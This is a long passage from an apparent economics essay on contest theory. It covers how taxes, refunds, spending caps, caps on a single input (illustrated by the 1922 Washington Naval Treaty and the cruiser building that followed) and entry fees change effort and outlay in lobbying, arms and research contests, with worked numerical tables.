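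Redistributing from leaders to laggards is therefore a poor way to limit spending in an all-pay contest, though it may be attractive for other reasons. It removes the main restraint on spending, which is the weaker side's poor chance of winning.

### Refunds for winners and losers

Refunds act like subsidies that depend on the result. *Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) found that in a lottery between equal rivals, refunding the winner produces the most net spending (effort minus refunds) and refunding the losers produces the least.

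Chowdhury and colleagues extend the comparison to unequal rivals and to refunds that one contestant pays the other. The table applies their equations to values of 8 and 2 and includes the taxes for comparison.

| Lottery contest, values 8 and 2 | Total effort | Contestants' outlay after refunds | Strong side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax or refund | 1.60 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 25% tax, government keeps the revenue | 1.28 | 1.60 | 80% |
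| 25% tax, equal rebate | 1.42 | 1.42 | 80% |
| 25% tax, revenue added to the prize | 1.60 | 1.60 | 80% |
| Outsider refunds the winner in full | 10.00 | 3.20 | 20% |
| Outsider refunds the loser in full | 2.69 | 1.55 | 70% |
| Winner refunds the loser in full | 1.60 | 1.60 | 80% |

When an outsider refunds the winner's spending, only the loser pays for its effort, and both sides spend heavily. In the equilibrium that Chowdhury and colleagues examine, the weak side spends 8 and the strong side 2, so the weak side wins four times in five. Neither side gains anything on average. A regulator who wants to limit contest spending should avoid this kind of refund above all.

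Refunding the loser also raises effort, because losing costs less, but the increase is much smaller. Whether the refund saves the contestants money depends on how evenly matched they are. If both value the prize at 2, a full refund raises total effort from 1 to 1.33 but lowers their combined spending, net of the refund, from 1 to 0.67. For our pair the saving is only about 3%. With values of 100 and 20, net spending rises from 16.7 to 18.0 in simulations by Chowdhury and colleagues, because the refund leads the weaker contestant to compete harder.

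In the simple lottery, making the winner refund any share of the loser's spending changes neither spending nor expected payoffs. Spending more raises the refund a contestant would receive after losing, but it also makes losing less likely and paying the rival's refund more likely, and these effects cancel exactly.

The reverse rule, under which the loser pays part of the winner's costs, raises effort. Chowdhury and colleagues compare it to the indemnities that victors impose after wars. The loser's share must be small when the rivals are unequal. In our pair, the weak side would expect a net loss from taking part if the loser had to pay more than about 6% of the winner's effort. At that limit, total effort is 1.7.

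The broad pattern also holds when bidders have private information. In *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits* (2026), bidders receive private, possibly related signals about the value of the prize. Under the paper's assumptions, refunding a fixed share of every losing bid never raises bidders' average payments and may lower them. Charging everyone a fee and returning it only to the winner makes bidders bid more, because the fee becomes part of the prize.

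## Caps when rivals are uncertain, numerous or compete by lottery

Private information also changes the effect of a rigid cap. In the all-pay auction with values of 8 and 2, both sides know who is stronger, so the weaker side usually gives up. A cap of 0.9 gives it a chance, which raises total effort by 44%. A contestant who doesn't know its rival's value has less reason to give up even without a cap.

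### Rivals who know only their own values

Suppose two contestants in an all-pay auction each value the prize at some amount between 0 and 8, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Matejka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, work out how much they spend. Without a cap, a contestant with value *v* spends *v*²/16, so one who values the prize at 8 spends 4 and one who values it at 2 spends 0.25. Neither needs to randomise, because a rival who doesn't know *v* can't predict what that contestant will spend.

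Under a cap of *m*, contestants with values above 2*m* spend exactly *m*, and everyone else spends the same as without the cap. With a cap of 2, a contestant with a value of 4 is indifferent between spending 1, as before, and spending 2. Spending 1 wins half the time, which is worth 2 and leaves an expected gain of 1. Spending 2 beats every rival with a lower value and ties with the rest, so it wins 75% of the time, which is worth 3 and also leaves an expected gain of 1. The cap makes contestants with values between 4 and about 5.7 spend more, and those with higher values spend less.

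On average, total effort falls from 2.67 to 2.33. Total effort always equals the prize's value to the winner minus the contestants' combined gain. The cap lowers the prize's average value to the winner from 5.33 to 5.17, because it gives two keen rivals equal chances of winning, whichever of them values the prize more. It also raises the combined gain from 2.67 to 2.83, because contestants with fairly high values win more often.

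*Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* proves the general result that no cap raises average effort, however many contestants there are, if they are alike in advance and their costs are linear or concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs no more than the one before. Matejka and colleagues independently reached the result for linear costs and showed that each further tightening of the cap lowers average effort.

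A cap can still raise spending in a particular contest. If both contestants happen to value the prize at 5, they spend a total of 3.13 without a cap and 4 with a cap of 2.

### Judging a cap before the rivals are known

A lobbying law applies to many contests over many years, and the legislature can't know how much each lobbyist values winning in each one. Matejka and colleagues therefore argue that legislators should judge a cap by its average effect, even if the lobbyists in each contest know one another's values exactly.

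That makes Che and Gale's result somewhat less worrying. Suppose both lobbyists' values again lie anywhere between 0 and 8, but each lobbyist now knows the other's value. A cap of 0.9 lowers average total effort from 2.22 to 1.31. The cap raises spending for the pair with values of 8 and 2, but it does so for only about 11% of possible pairs. In many of the others, both lobbyists have high and similar values, and the cap reduces their spending. With values of 8 and 6, for example, total spending falls from 5.25 to 1.8.

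Matejka and colleagues prove that tightening a binding cap always lowers average spending when there are two lobbyists and their values are evenly spread. A regulator writing a rule for one industry with an obvious leader is in a different position, because it already knows roughly which pair it faces.

They also find that the best cap is zero, a ban on effort, if all effort is waste and the aim is to maximise the contestants' combined gain. In the example, a ban leaves the prize to a coin toss and raises the contestants' average combined gain from 2.67 to 4. But for the pair with values of 8 and 2, it would lower the combined gain from 6 to 5. When lobbyists have private information, the finding that a ban is best also requires a condition on how values are distributed, which evenly spread values meet.

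Matejka and colleagues say their assumption that each interest group acts as a single calculating player is especially doubtful. Real lobbies are often loose coalitions whose members leave the work to one another.

### Costs that rise faster than effort

Money costs usually rise in proportion to spending, but the cost of work rises faster than the hours worked, because the tenth hour of a day is harder than the first. *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* shows that when costs are convex in this way, a cap can raise average effort even among contestants who are alike in advance, provided there are enough of them or the cost of effort rises steeply enough.

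The effect of a cap on total effort can depend heavily on the number of contestants. Suppose values for the prize lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the cost of effort is its square. With two contestants, every binding cap lowers average total effort. With ten, the cap that raises effort most increases the total by only 2%, from 1.58 to 1.62. With a hundred, a cap of 0.1 raises the total from 1.95 to about 5.

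Without the cap, only contestants with values close to 1 make a serious effort in the contest of a hundred, and the keenest make an effort of nearly 1. Under the cap of 0.1, the maximum effort costs only 0.01, so a one-in-fifty chance of winning is worth having for anyone whose value is above 0.5. About fifty contestants therefore make an effort of 0.1 each. Total effort more than doubles, but the total cost to the contestants falls by about half, from 0.98 to 0.5. The cap has therefore failed if the regulator wanted to reduce effort itself, but not if the aim was to reduce the burden on contestants.

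### Rivals who differ in advance

The results for linear costs assume that no contestant looks stronger than another before the contest begins. Sahuguet's (2006) *Caps in asymmetric all-pay auctions with incomplete information* drops that assumption. Each side still knows only its own value, but one side's value comes from a wider range. Sahuguet proves that, when values within each range are equally likely, a cap slightly below the highest effort anyone would otherwise make raises average total effort.

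The increase is very small, however. Suppose the strong side's value lies between 0 and 8 and the weak side's between 0 and 2. Without a cap, neither side spends more than 1.6, and average total effort is 0.978. By Sahuguet's equations, the cap that raises effort most is about 1.45, and it adds less than 0.03%. Caps below about 1.38 lower the total, and a cap of 0.9 lowers it by 5%. Even if the strong side's range is a hundred times as wide as the weak side's, the best cap adds less than 0.2%.

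Che and Gale's result therefore still holds in that a cap can raise total spending, but only slightly, at least when values are evenly spread. When each side's value is uncertain, a contestant near the dividing line may change its effort sharply, but few contestants are near that line at any given cap, so no single cap brings in the whole weak side at once.

In *Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information and Bid Caps*, Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2014) study a contest in which the prize is worth the same to both sides, but one side is better informed about its value. They find that, as with known values, high caps leave average total effort unchanged even when they bind, while some lower caps raise it.

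In a simple example, a cap raises average total effort. The prize is worth either 8 or 1 to both sides, with equal probability, and only one side knows which. Without a cap, average total effort is 2.75. With a cap of 1.9, the uninformed side always spends 1.9, while the informed side spends 1.9 when the prize is worth 8 and stays out when it is worth 1. Average total effort rises to 2.85.

Einy and colleagues also found that the better-informed side can gain less than its rival under a cap. With a cap of 0.8 in the example, the informed side again stays out when the prize is worth 1, since it would spend 0.8 to tie and win only 0.5 on average. Its rival spends 0.8 and wins the prize, gaining 0.2. When the prize is worth 8, both spend 0.8 and each expects to gain 3.2. On average, the uninformed side gains 1.7 and the informed side 1.6. Without a cap, the informed side would gain 1.75 and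 its rival nothing.

A cap's effect is less clear when each contestant has its own clue to the prize's value and the clues are related. Chen (2019), in *On the effects of bid caps in all-pay auctions*, separates three effects of a cap on what a contestant expects to pay. The first, tied to the contestant's own clue, weakens competition. The second strengthens it by easing the "winner's curse", the danger of winning because one has overestimated the prize. The third comes from what a contestant's clue suggests about its rivals' clues, and it weakens competition under a low cap but strengthens it under a high one.

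### Many contestants

Olszewski and Siegel study contests with many contestants and many prizes, such as college admissions and research grants. Suppose the value contestants place on a prize is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are enough identical prizes for half of them. Without a cap, everyone in the top half spends 0.5, which is what a prize is worth to the contestant in the middle, so average effort across all contestants is 0.25.

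With a cap of 0.25, everyone whose value is above one third spends 0.25. These two thirds of the contestants compete for enough prizes for half of all contestants, so each has a three-in-four chance of winning. For a contestant whose value is one third, that chance is worth 0.25. Average effort falls to 0.17 because the extra contestants spend less than the top half saves.

Olszewski and Siegel prove that with linear or concave costs, every binding cap lowers total effort once the contest is large enough. The result doesn't depend on private information, since it holds even if all the contestants know one another's values. They attribute it to the fact that contestants in a large contest all face nearly the same competition, because each competes against everyone else.

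When there are only two contestants, they can face very different competition. In the all-pay auction with values of 8 and 2, the strong contestant always competes, while the weak one stays out three times in four. That is why a cap just below 1 can bring the weak contestant in all at once. In a large contest, a small change in the cap only slightly moves the cutoff between competing and staying out.

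The same reasoning covers small contests with private information if the rivals are alike in advance, since each then expects the same competition. But the theorem gives no threshold for how many contestants make a contest large, and an industry with three or four leading firms may be closer to the two-sided case.

Soft caps never raise total effort in a large contest, whatever the shape of the costs. In the example, the contestant in the middle will bear a cost of at most 0.5 to win a prize. A fine makes effort more costly, so this contestant exerts less effort for the same 0.5, while the same half of the contestants still win. Olszewski and Siegel show that soft caps also don't raise total effort when contestants have different costs. Che and Gale found that they could raise spending between two such rivals, because a fine can make the two more equal, but a fine hardly changes who wins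 among thousands.

A rigid cap in a large contest can raise effort if costs are convex. Suppose each unit of effort up to 0.25 costs 1 and each further unit costs 4. Without a cap, the top half each exert 0.3125 units of effort at a cost of 0.5, and average effort is 0.156. A rigid cap of 0.25 raises the average to 0.167. No contestant is worse off, because those at the top avoid the effort that costs 4 per unit and those in the middle get a chance at a prize at low cost.

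*Bid caps in large contests* (2019), the published version of the work, shows that in a large contest rigid caps always lower contestants' total costs, even when they raise total effort, while soft caps have almost no effect on costs. Someone who wants to relieve overworked applicants would therefore choose a rigid cap, while someone who thinks the effort itself is harmful would be safer with a soft one.

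### Lottery contests

Luck removes the paradox in the simplest lottery contest. With values of 8 and 2 and no cap, the strong side spends 1.28 and the weak side 0.32. Suppose a cap *m* holds the strong side below 1.28. If the weak side spends *y*, another unit of effort raises its chance of winning by *m*/(*y* + *m*)². Since the prize is worth 2 to it, the weak side adds effort until

2*m*/(*y* + *m*)² = 1, which gives *y* + *m* = √(2*m*).

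The left side of the second equation is total effort, so lowering the cap lowers the total. For example, a cap of 0.72 reduces total effort from 1.6 to 1.2, while the weak side's effort rises from 0.32 to 0.48. At a cap of 0.5, the two sides spend the same amount. At any lower cap, both sides spend the maximum allowed, so total effort is 2*m*.

As in the all-pay auction, the weak side spends more under the cap, but the increase is much smaller. Klunover and Morgan (2019), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, restate Yildirim's rule that, in a broad class of lottery contests, a contestant who is behind spends more when its rival spends less, while a contestant who is ahead spends less. In the example, the cap cuts the strong side's spending by 0.56, and the weak side raises its own by only 0.16. The weak side was already competing, so the cap cannot bring it back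 into contests it had abandoned.

Klunover and Morgan add a caution about effort that comes in large, indivisible units, such as aircraft carriers. When rivals value the prize differently, limiting the available levels of effort can push a contestant far from what it would otherwise spend, or leave no stable pair of fixed efforts.

A cap still shifts the prize towards the side that values it less. A cap of 0.72 lowers the strong side's chance of winning from 80% to 60%. The contestants spend less, but their combined expected gain falls from 5.20 to 4.40. The strong side's expected gain falls from 5.12 to 4.08, while the weak side's rises from 0.08 to 0.32.

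Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that two results from the all-pay auction do not hold in a lottery. One is Che and Gale's finding that a cap can raise total spending, and the other is that excluding the contestant who values the prize most can raise it. Fu and colleagues extended the result on caps to other noisy contests with several contestants, where an organiser who wants the most effort should impose no cap, rigid or soft.

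Fu and colleagues also consider an organiser who values tax revenue as well as effort. Some soft cap is always better for that organiser than a rigid one, and it may be better than no cap. In a lottery, a soft cap can lower effort while raising total outlay, which is effort plus fines. For example, if contestants with values of 8 and 2 face a cap of 0.5 and a fine equal to any effort above it, the stronger contestant cuts its effort to 0.89 and the weaker one raises its effort to 0.44. Total effort falls from 1.6 to 1.33, but the stronger contestant pays a fine of 0.39, so total outlay rises to 1.72. In the all-pay auction, by contrast, a monetary fine leaves total outlay unchanged if the contestants have equal costs and the judge is impartial.

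The result depends on who else is competing. Fu and colleagues show in an appendix that with two strong contestants and one very weak one, even an organiser who puts some weight on revenue may do best without a cap. The two strong contestants already compete hard with each other, and a charge high enough to help the weak one would discourage them both.

### How decisive effort must be

The contest is a simple lottery when *r*, the power applied to each side's effort, equals one, and it approaches an all-pay auction as *r* rises without limit. Caps begin to raise spending at some value of *r* above one.

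For two contestants and powers up to one, the appendix gives a condition under which a soft cap beats no cap. If the organiser cares only about effort, and *v* is the weak side's value divided by the strong side's, the condition becomes

*r*(1 − *v*ʳ)/(1 + *v*ʳ) > 1/(1 + *v*).

The condition fails for any power of one or less. At a power of one, the left side is (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*), which is always smaller than the right side.

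The same inequality also applies to a loose rigid cap, as long as both sides always compete. It holds when the weak side adds more than one unit of effort for each unit the cap cuts from the strong side's effort. With values of 8 and 2, this first happens at a power of about 1.18, where the increase in total effort is negligible. From about 1.19, the weak side sometimes stays out, as it does in the all-pay auction, and a cap can then bring it back into the contest. The table gives average total effort for this pair.

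| Power | Chance of winning when outspending a rival three to one | No cap | Cap just below the strong side's usual effort | Cap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple lottery) | 75% | 1.60 | Just under 1.60 | 1.34 |
| 1.2 | 79% | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 1.32 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

At a power of two, the totals already match those of the all-pay auction, although an outspent rival still wins one time in ten. A cap can therefore backfire even when luck affects who wins. This requires a higher power when the rivals are more evenly matched. With values of 3 and 2, the weaker side always competes until the power reaches about 1.54, and this threshold rises to two when the values are equal.

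The choice of model therefore matters for policy. A cap of 0.9 lowers total effort by 16% if outspending a rival three to one gives a 75% chance of winning, but raises it by 23% if the chance is 84%. A regulator would have to know which is right, and few real contests supply enough data to tell.

An organiser who wants effort can use luck in place of a cap. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) found a setting in which an all-pay contest with a cap is the best design when the organiser observes effort perfectly, and a lottery-type contest with a suitable power does equally well.

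### Where a cap raises total effort

The table assumes that coin tosses settle ties and that the judge has no favourite. "Lowers" and "raises" describe how a binding cap changes average total effort.

| Setting | Cost of effort | Effect of the cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay, two unequal rivals, values known | Linear | Raises in a middle range, lowers if very tight | Che and Gale |
| The same, averaged over evenly spread values | Linear | Lowers | Matejka and colleagues |
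| All-pay, private values, rivals alike in advance | Linear or concave | Lowers | *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* |
| The same | Convex | Can raise, with many contestants or steep enough costs | *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps* |
| All-pay, private values, one side stronger in advance | Linear | Loose caps raise very slightly, tighter ones lower | Sahuguet |
| All-pay, same value to both, one side better informed | Linear | No change if high, some lower caps raise | Einy and colleagues |
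| All-pay, very many contestants | Linear or concave | Lowers | Olszewski and Siegel |
| The same | Convex | Can raise | Olszewski and Siegel |
| The same, soft cap | Any | Lowers | Olszewski and Siegel |
| Simple lottery | Linear | Lowers | Fang |
| Lottery with a power of 1.5, values 8 and 2 | Linear | Raises in a middle range, lowers if very tight | Calculated from the model |

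## Capping one input when rivals compete with several

The caps in the models above cover everything a contestant can do to win, but real caps seldom do. A campaign spending limit may bind a candidate but not the outside groups that support them, and a limit on training compute leaves an AI developer free to look for better algorithms. If *x* is the capped input and *y* is the uncapped one, the savings from capping *x* depend mainly on how well *y* can replace it.

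Two simple cases mark the extremes. In both, two equal rivals value the prize at 8, a unit of either input costs 1, and the contest is a lottery. Without a cap, the rivals spend 4 in total. The cap limits each rival to 0.1 units of *x*.

### When the free input is a perfect substitute

Suppose a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of all the *x* and *y* that the two sides use. Only the sum of *x* and *y* matters, and each side wants a sum of 2. If both sides used only *x* before the cap, each now uses 0.1 of *x* and 1.9 of *y*. Spending on *y* rises by as much as spending on *x* falls, so the cap saves nothing.

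The uncapped input, *y*, will usually be somewhat less effective or more expensive than the capped input, *x*, or rivals would already be using it. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests with multiple investment opportunities*, showed that when the effects of inputs add up, each side uses only the input with the most effect for its cost. A regulator who looked at past spending might therefore see no spending on *y* and wrongly conclude that *x* had no substitute.

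If a unit of *y* costs 1.25 instead of 1, a loose cap saves more than a tight one. With a cap of 1.6, each side spends 1.6 on *x* and buys no *y* because it isn't worth the price, so total spending falls from 4 to 3.2. As the cap drops below 1.6, each side replaces every lost unit of *x* with a more expensive unit of *y*, and total spending rises again. A complete ban on *x* works like a 25% tax on effort, which lowers effort but leaves total spending at 4.

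If the uncapped input has diminishing returns, it only partly replaces the capped one. Suppose *x* counts in full but *y* adds only its square root to a side's effort. Without a cap, each side spends 1.5 on *x* and 0.25 on *y*, so the two sides' total is 3.5. A ban on *x* raises each side's spending on *y* to 1. Half of the money saved on *x* therefore goes into *y*, and the total falls to 2.

Banning *y* instead would raise the total from 3.5 to 4, because the first units of *y* gain ground cheaply and the rivals would have to replace them with more *x*. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, found more generally that an extra input used by both sides can lower total spending when inputs add up and have diminishing returns.

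### When success needs both inputs

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008), in *Multi-activity contests*, studied the opposite case, in which each side's strength is the product of its inputs, each raised to some power. With two inputs, strength is *x*ᵃ*y*ᵇ, and a side's chance of winning is its share of all sides' combined strength. A side with none of one input has zero strength, however much it has of the other.

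If both powers are one half, each of the two equal rivals spends 1 on *x* and 1 on *y*. When *x* is capped at 0.1, each still spends 1 on *y*, so total spending falls by the full amount cut from *x*, from 4 to 2.2.

The cap doesn't change spending on *y* because it weakens both sides in the same proportion. Each has less *x* to combine with its *y*, but an extra unit of *y* improves its chances as much as before. The cap also makes the contest less decisive, since differences in *x* can no longer affect who wins.

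This cap raises each side's expected gain from 2 to 2.9, but it also gives each a strong reason to cheat. At the cap, the next small amount of *x* is worth ten times what it costs, and Arbatskaya and Mialon show that the temptation grows as the cap gets tighter. With perfect substitutes at equal cost, there is no such temptation because a little more *x* is worth only what it costs. An absence of cheating therefore doesn't show that a cap is working, since rivals may have found another way to compete.

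Hausken objects that the product form becomes less realistic as the number of inputs grows. A presidential campaign can win without negative advertising or without canvassing, but in the product model leaving out either guarantees defeat.

### When the rivals have different strengths

In the product case, one formula gives each side's spending on *y*. If a side increases *y* by 1%, its odds of winning rise by *b*%, and its chance of winning, *p*, rises by *p*(1 − *p*) times *b*%. With a prize worth *v*, the side keeps adding *y* until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

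spending on *y* = *bvp*(1 − *p*).

The last part, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 when the rivals are evenly matched, 0.16 when one side wins 80% of the time and 0.09 when it wins 90%. Rivals therefore spend most on the uncapped input when the contest is close. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that restricting one input raises effort on the others if and only if the restriction makes the contest closer.

The table applies their equations to rivals who both value the prize at 8, with both powers set to one half and a cap of 0.1 units of *x*. A disadvantaged side pays 4 per unit where the other side pays 1. The fourth row is equivalent to the usual pair with values of 8 and 2, except that the weak side's spending is counted at that side's higher cost.

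| Who has a disadvantage | Spending on *y*, no cap | Spending on *y*, cap | Total spending, no cap | Total spending, cap | Chance of winning for the side better at *y*, or otherwise the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.20 | 50%, unchanged |
| Weak side, in *x* only | 1.78 | 2.00 | 3.56 | 2.50 | Falls from 67% to 50% |
| Weak side, in *y* only | 1.78 | 1.78 | 3.56 | 1.98 | 67%, unchanged |
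| Weak side, in both | 1.28 | 1.78 | 2.56 | 2.28 | Falls from 80% to 67% |
| One side in *x*, the other in *y* | 2.00 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 2.28 | Rises from 50% to 67% |

When the weak side is worse at both inputs, almost two thirds of the money saved on *x* goes into *y*, even though *y* can't substitute for *x*. The cap takes away half of the strong side's advantage, which makes *y* more worth buying for both sides. In the last row, the cap removes the input that kept one side level with its rival, so the contest becomes lopsided and spending on both inputs falls.

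A cap on *x* can even raise total spending in this model, but only if the strong side's advantage in *x* is very large. When the rivals are equally good at *y*, that advantage has to be at least about 34 to one.

### How long the rivals have to adjust

Even a perfect substitute takes time to build or learn. If *y* took three years to prepare, the cap of 0.1 in the first example would at first cut total spending from 4 to 0.2, but the total would return to 4 after three years. An early evaluation of a cap will therefore tend to overstate its lasting savings.

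*Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012) models a contest in which rivals choose long-run efforts, see each other's choices, and then choose short-run efforts. They spend less than rivals who choose everything at once, because a visible early lead makes the rest of the contest less close and discourages further spending. A cap on long-run effort could remove that discouragement.

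### Battleships and cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is a well-documented cap on one input. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers). The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a new capital ship for ten years. The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage.

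Any other warship could displace at most 10,000 tons and carry guns of at most 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. Fanning (1995), in *Peace and Disarmament*, traces this deliberate gap to a quarrel over submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, so Britain refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers that were its main defence against them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, settled for limits on the size and guns of each ship. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, says those limits came from Britain's existing *Hawkins* class, cruisers of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns.

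Cruiser programmes soon followed. Japan began four 10,000-ton cruisers in 1923, and that year the British naval staff recommended seventeen. The General Board, which advised the US Navy on ships, asked for sixteen. In September 1925, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive predicted a new arms race in cruisers instead of battleships. It said five British ships were under construction and would cost about £3 million each.

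The Americans moved more slowly. Congress authorised eight cruisers in December 1924 but did not fund them at first. Two years later, five were under way, and TIME reported that President Coolidge had asked to postpone the other three in the hope of a new agreement. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to produce one, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. Congress then passed its largest naval construction bill in a decade.

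### What the treaty caused

The treaty's clearest effect was on the design of cruisers. The maximum size allowed for each ship became the standard, much as lobbyists in Che and Gale's model bunch at a cap. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931) criticised the conference for creating a type of ship "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European navies' war experience gave no reason to want it. Britain's Admiralty built up to the limit, then struggled to fit 8-inch guns and enough armour into 10,000 tons. By 1926 one of its senior officials was suggesting smaller guns.

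Even here the treaty wasn't the only cause. Fanning found that American officers had wanted 10,000-ton cruisers since the war because of the long distances in the Pacific, and a 1920 plan called for ten of them.

It is harder to say how many of the cruisers were built because of the treaty. Japan's 1920 building plan already included twelve. Britain wanted cruisers to protect its trade routes regardless of the limits on battleships, and Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin also presented building them as a way to reduce shipyard unemployment. Many American cruisers were old and slow, and the navy had commissioned none between 1908 and 1923.

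There is good evidence that Japan's navy deliberately replaced battleships with cruisers. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that the navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships. These cruisers were also faster and more heavily gunned than their American counterparts.

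Cruiser building could have increased even if cruisers could not replace battleships. In 1921 the United States had the shipyards to outbuild every other country, and Coolidge later said that its programme would have given it first place at sea. The treaty instead gave Britain equality and guaranteed Japan 60% of the American tonnage, which made the contest closer. In the product model, a closer contest raises spending on the uncapped input. Japan's skill at designing cruisers had the same effect. The growth in cruiser programmes therefore fits both models and can't show which describes the navies better.

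Some evidence suggests that the treaty held back cruiser building. According to Costlow, Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might limit. Coolidge's postponement of three cruisers fits that account. In a February 1927 message to Congress, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, Coolidge said that far-reaching programmes existed but that he did not believe competitive building of the unlimited types had begun. He had a reason to play down any competition, since he was about to propose new talks. But according to the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 24, 1926*, he had also told reporters two months earlier that the American fleet should meet the country's own needs "rather irrespective" of what others built.

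American cruisers replaced only a small part of the tonnage that the treaty removed. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The eight cruisers authorised in 1924 came to about 80,000 tons, and even the sixteen that the General Board wanted would have come to 160,000. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because half of the ships on Hughes's original scrapping list were old. It also leaves out aircraft carriers, and a ton of cruiser need not cost the same as a ton of battleship. Still, these figures are far from the one-for-one replacement in the first model.

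Writers also disagree about how much of the saving on battleships came from the treaty. Costlow argues that governments were already cutting back. From 1919 Britain planned as if it would fight no major war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said privately that his country had no chance of completing its planned fleet. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues instead that a three-sided race in capital ships was under way and that agreement was hardly inevitable. Both may be partly right. Tight budgets would probably have stopped some of the ships, but each government would have found it harder to cancel them if its rivals had not done the same.

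The cap arguably saved a good deal on battleships, made cruisers larger and moved some of the rivalry into them. The size of that shift depends on how many cruisers the navies would have built without a treaty. Many ships dated from before the war, which, together with the plans of 1920, suggests that the number was well above zero.

The governments responded in London in 1930 by widening the cap to cover cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives Japan's limits as 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and 100,450 tons of light ones. Fanning notes that the delegates paid almost no attention to aircraft carriers, the ships that would matter most in the 1940s.

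## Entry fees and auctioned places in research tournaments

An entry fee reduces the number of competitors, whereas the Washington treaty limited what five navies could build but left all five competing. Economists have studied such fees closely in research tournaments, where a sponsor promises a fixed prize for the best result by a deadline.

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a tournament for a steam locomotive, and George and Robert Stephenson won the £500 first prize with the *Rocket*. In 1991 Lockheed's F-22 won a "fly-off" for a new American fighter, and with it a production contract then estimated at more than $90 billion. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) give both examples in *Acquisition Reform* and argue that tournaments could save the Pentagon much of the cost of supervising its contractors.

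In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) explains why an ordinary research contract often fails. The sponsor can't observe how hard a firm works, and a court can't verify how good the result is. In a tournament, the sponsor only has to compare the results and pay the promised prize.

### Too many researchers

In Taylor's model, a firm can pay a fixed cost in each period for one draw from a known distribution of innovations. It submits its best draw at the deadline. Taylor proved that a firm's best plan is to keep drawing until it has an innovation above some threshold.

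Suppose each draw costs 1 and produces an innovation equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The prize is 10, and the deadline is too distant to matter. With two firms, each stops once it has an innovation worth at least 0.8, which takes five draws on average. A draw meets that threshold 20% of the time, and a firm that meets it wins half the time, so each draw gives a firm a 10% chance of the prize. That chance is worth 1, the cost of the draw. With five firms, the threshold falls to 0.5, and each firm makes two draws on average.

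In both cases the firms together spend 10, the whole value of the prize. The winning innovation averages 0.93 with two firms and 0.92 with five, so the sponsor gets slightly less for the same prize. Taylor concludes that free entry is not optimal, because each researcher puts in less effort as more enter. A tighter deadline can leave the firms with a profit, and an entry fee then limits the number of firms and gives the sponsor some of that profit.

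### What a fee does to effort and outlay

The model becomes simpler if each firm decides in advance how many draws to make. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) show in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* that a firm's chance of holding the best innovation then equals its share of all the draws, which makes the tournament a lottery contest.

If *n* equal firms compete for a prize of 90, each spends 90(*n* − 1)/*n*² on research and expects to gain 90/*n*² before any fee. With three firms the gain is 10 each, and with four it is 5.6. Three firms will therefore enter at a fee of 10, if they decide one after another and enter whenever they can at least break even.

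| Entry fee | Firms | Total effort | Total fees | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ten firms available | 10 | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| 10 | 3 | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| 15 | 2 | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| 22.5 | 2 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

Raising the fee from 10 to 22.5 cuts effort by a quarter, but total outlay stays at 90 because both fees leave the entrants with no gain. Two firms enter at a fee of 15, as they do at 22.5, but each keeps a gain of 7.5, so total outlay is lower. Above 22.5, only one firm enters and can win with almost no research, which is a problem for a sponsor who wants an invention, though not for a regulator who regards the effort as waste.

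The number of entrants is uncertain if the firms decide at the same time. Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022) show in *Contests with entry fees* that when the fee is too high for all the available firms to break even if they all enter, each enters with some probability below one. If three firms face the fee of 22.5, each enters 70% of the time. All three enter about a third of the time, and none enters about 3% of the time. Total effort averages 40 and total outlay about 88.

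These figures assume that the sponsor keeps the fees. If it adds them to the prize, two firms paying 22.5 each compete for 135 instead of 90, and their total effort rises from 45 to 67.5.

### Why two firms can be enough

Fullerton and McAfee ask how a sponsor can buy a given amount of research most cheaply. Suppose the sponsor wants 60 units of research, and each unit costs a firm 1. With three equal firms, the sponsor needs a prize of 90 and collects 30 in entry fees, for a net cost of 60. With two equal firms, it needs a prize of 120 because two firms compete less hard than three for the same prize. But it collects 60 in fees, so the net cost is again 60.

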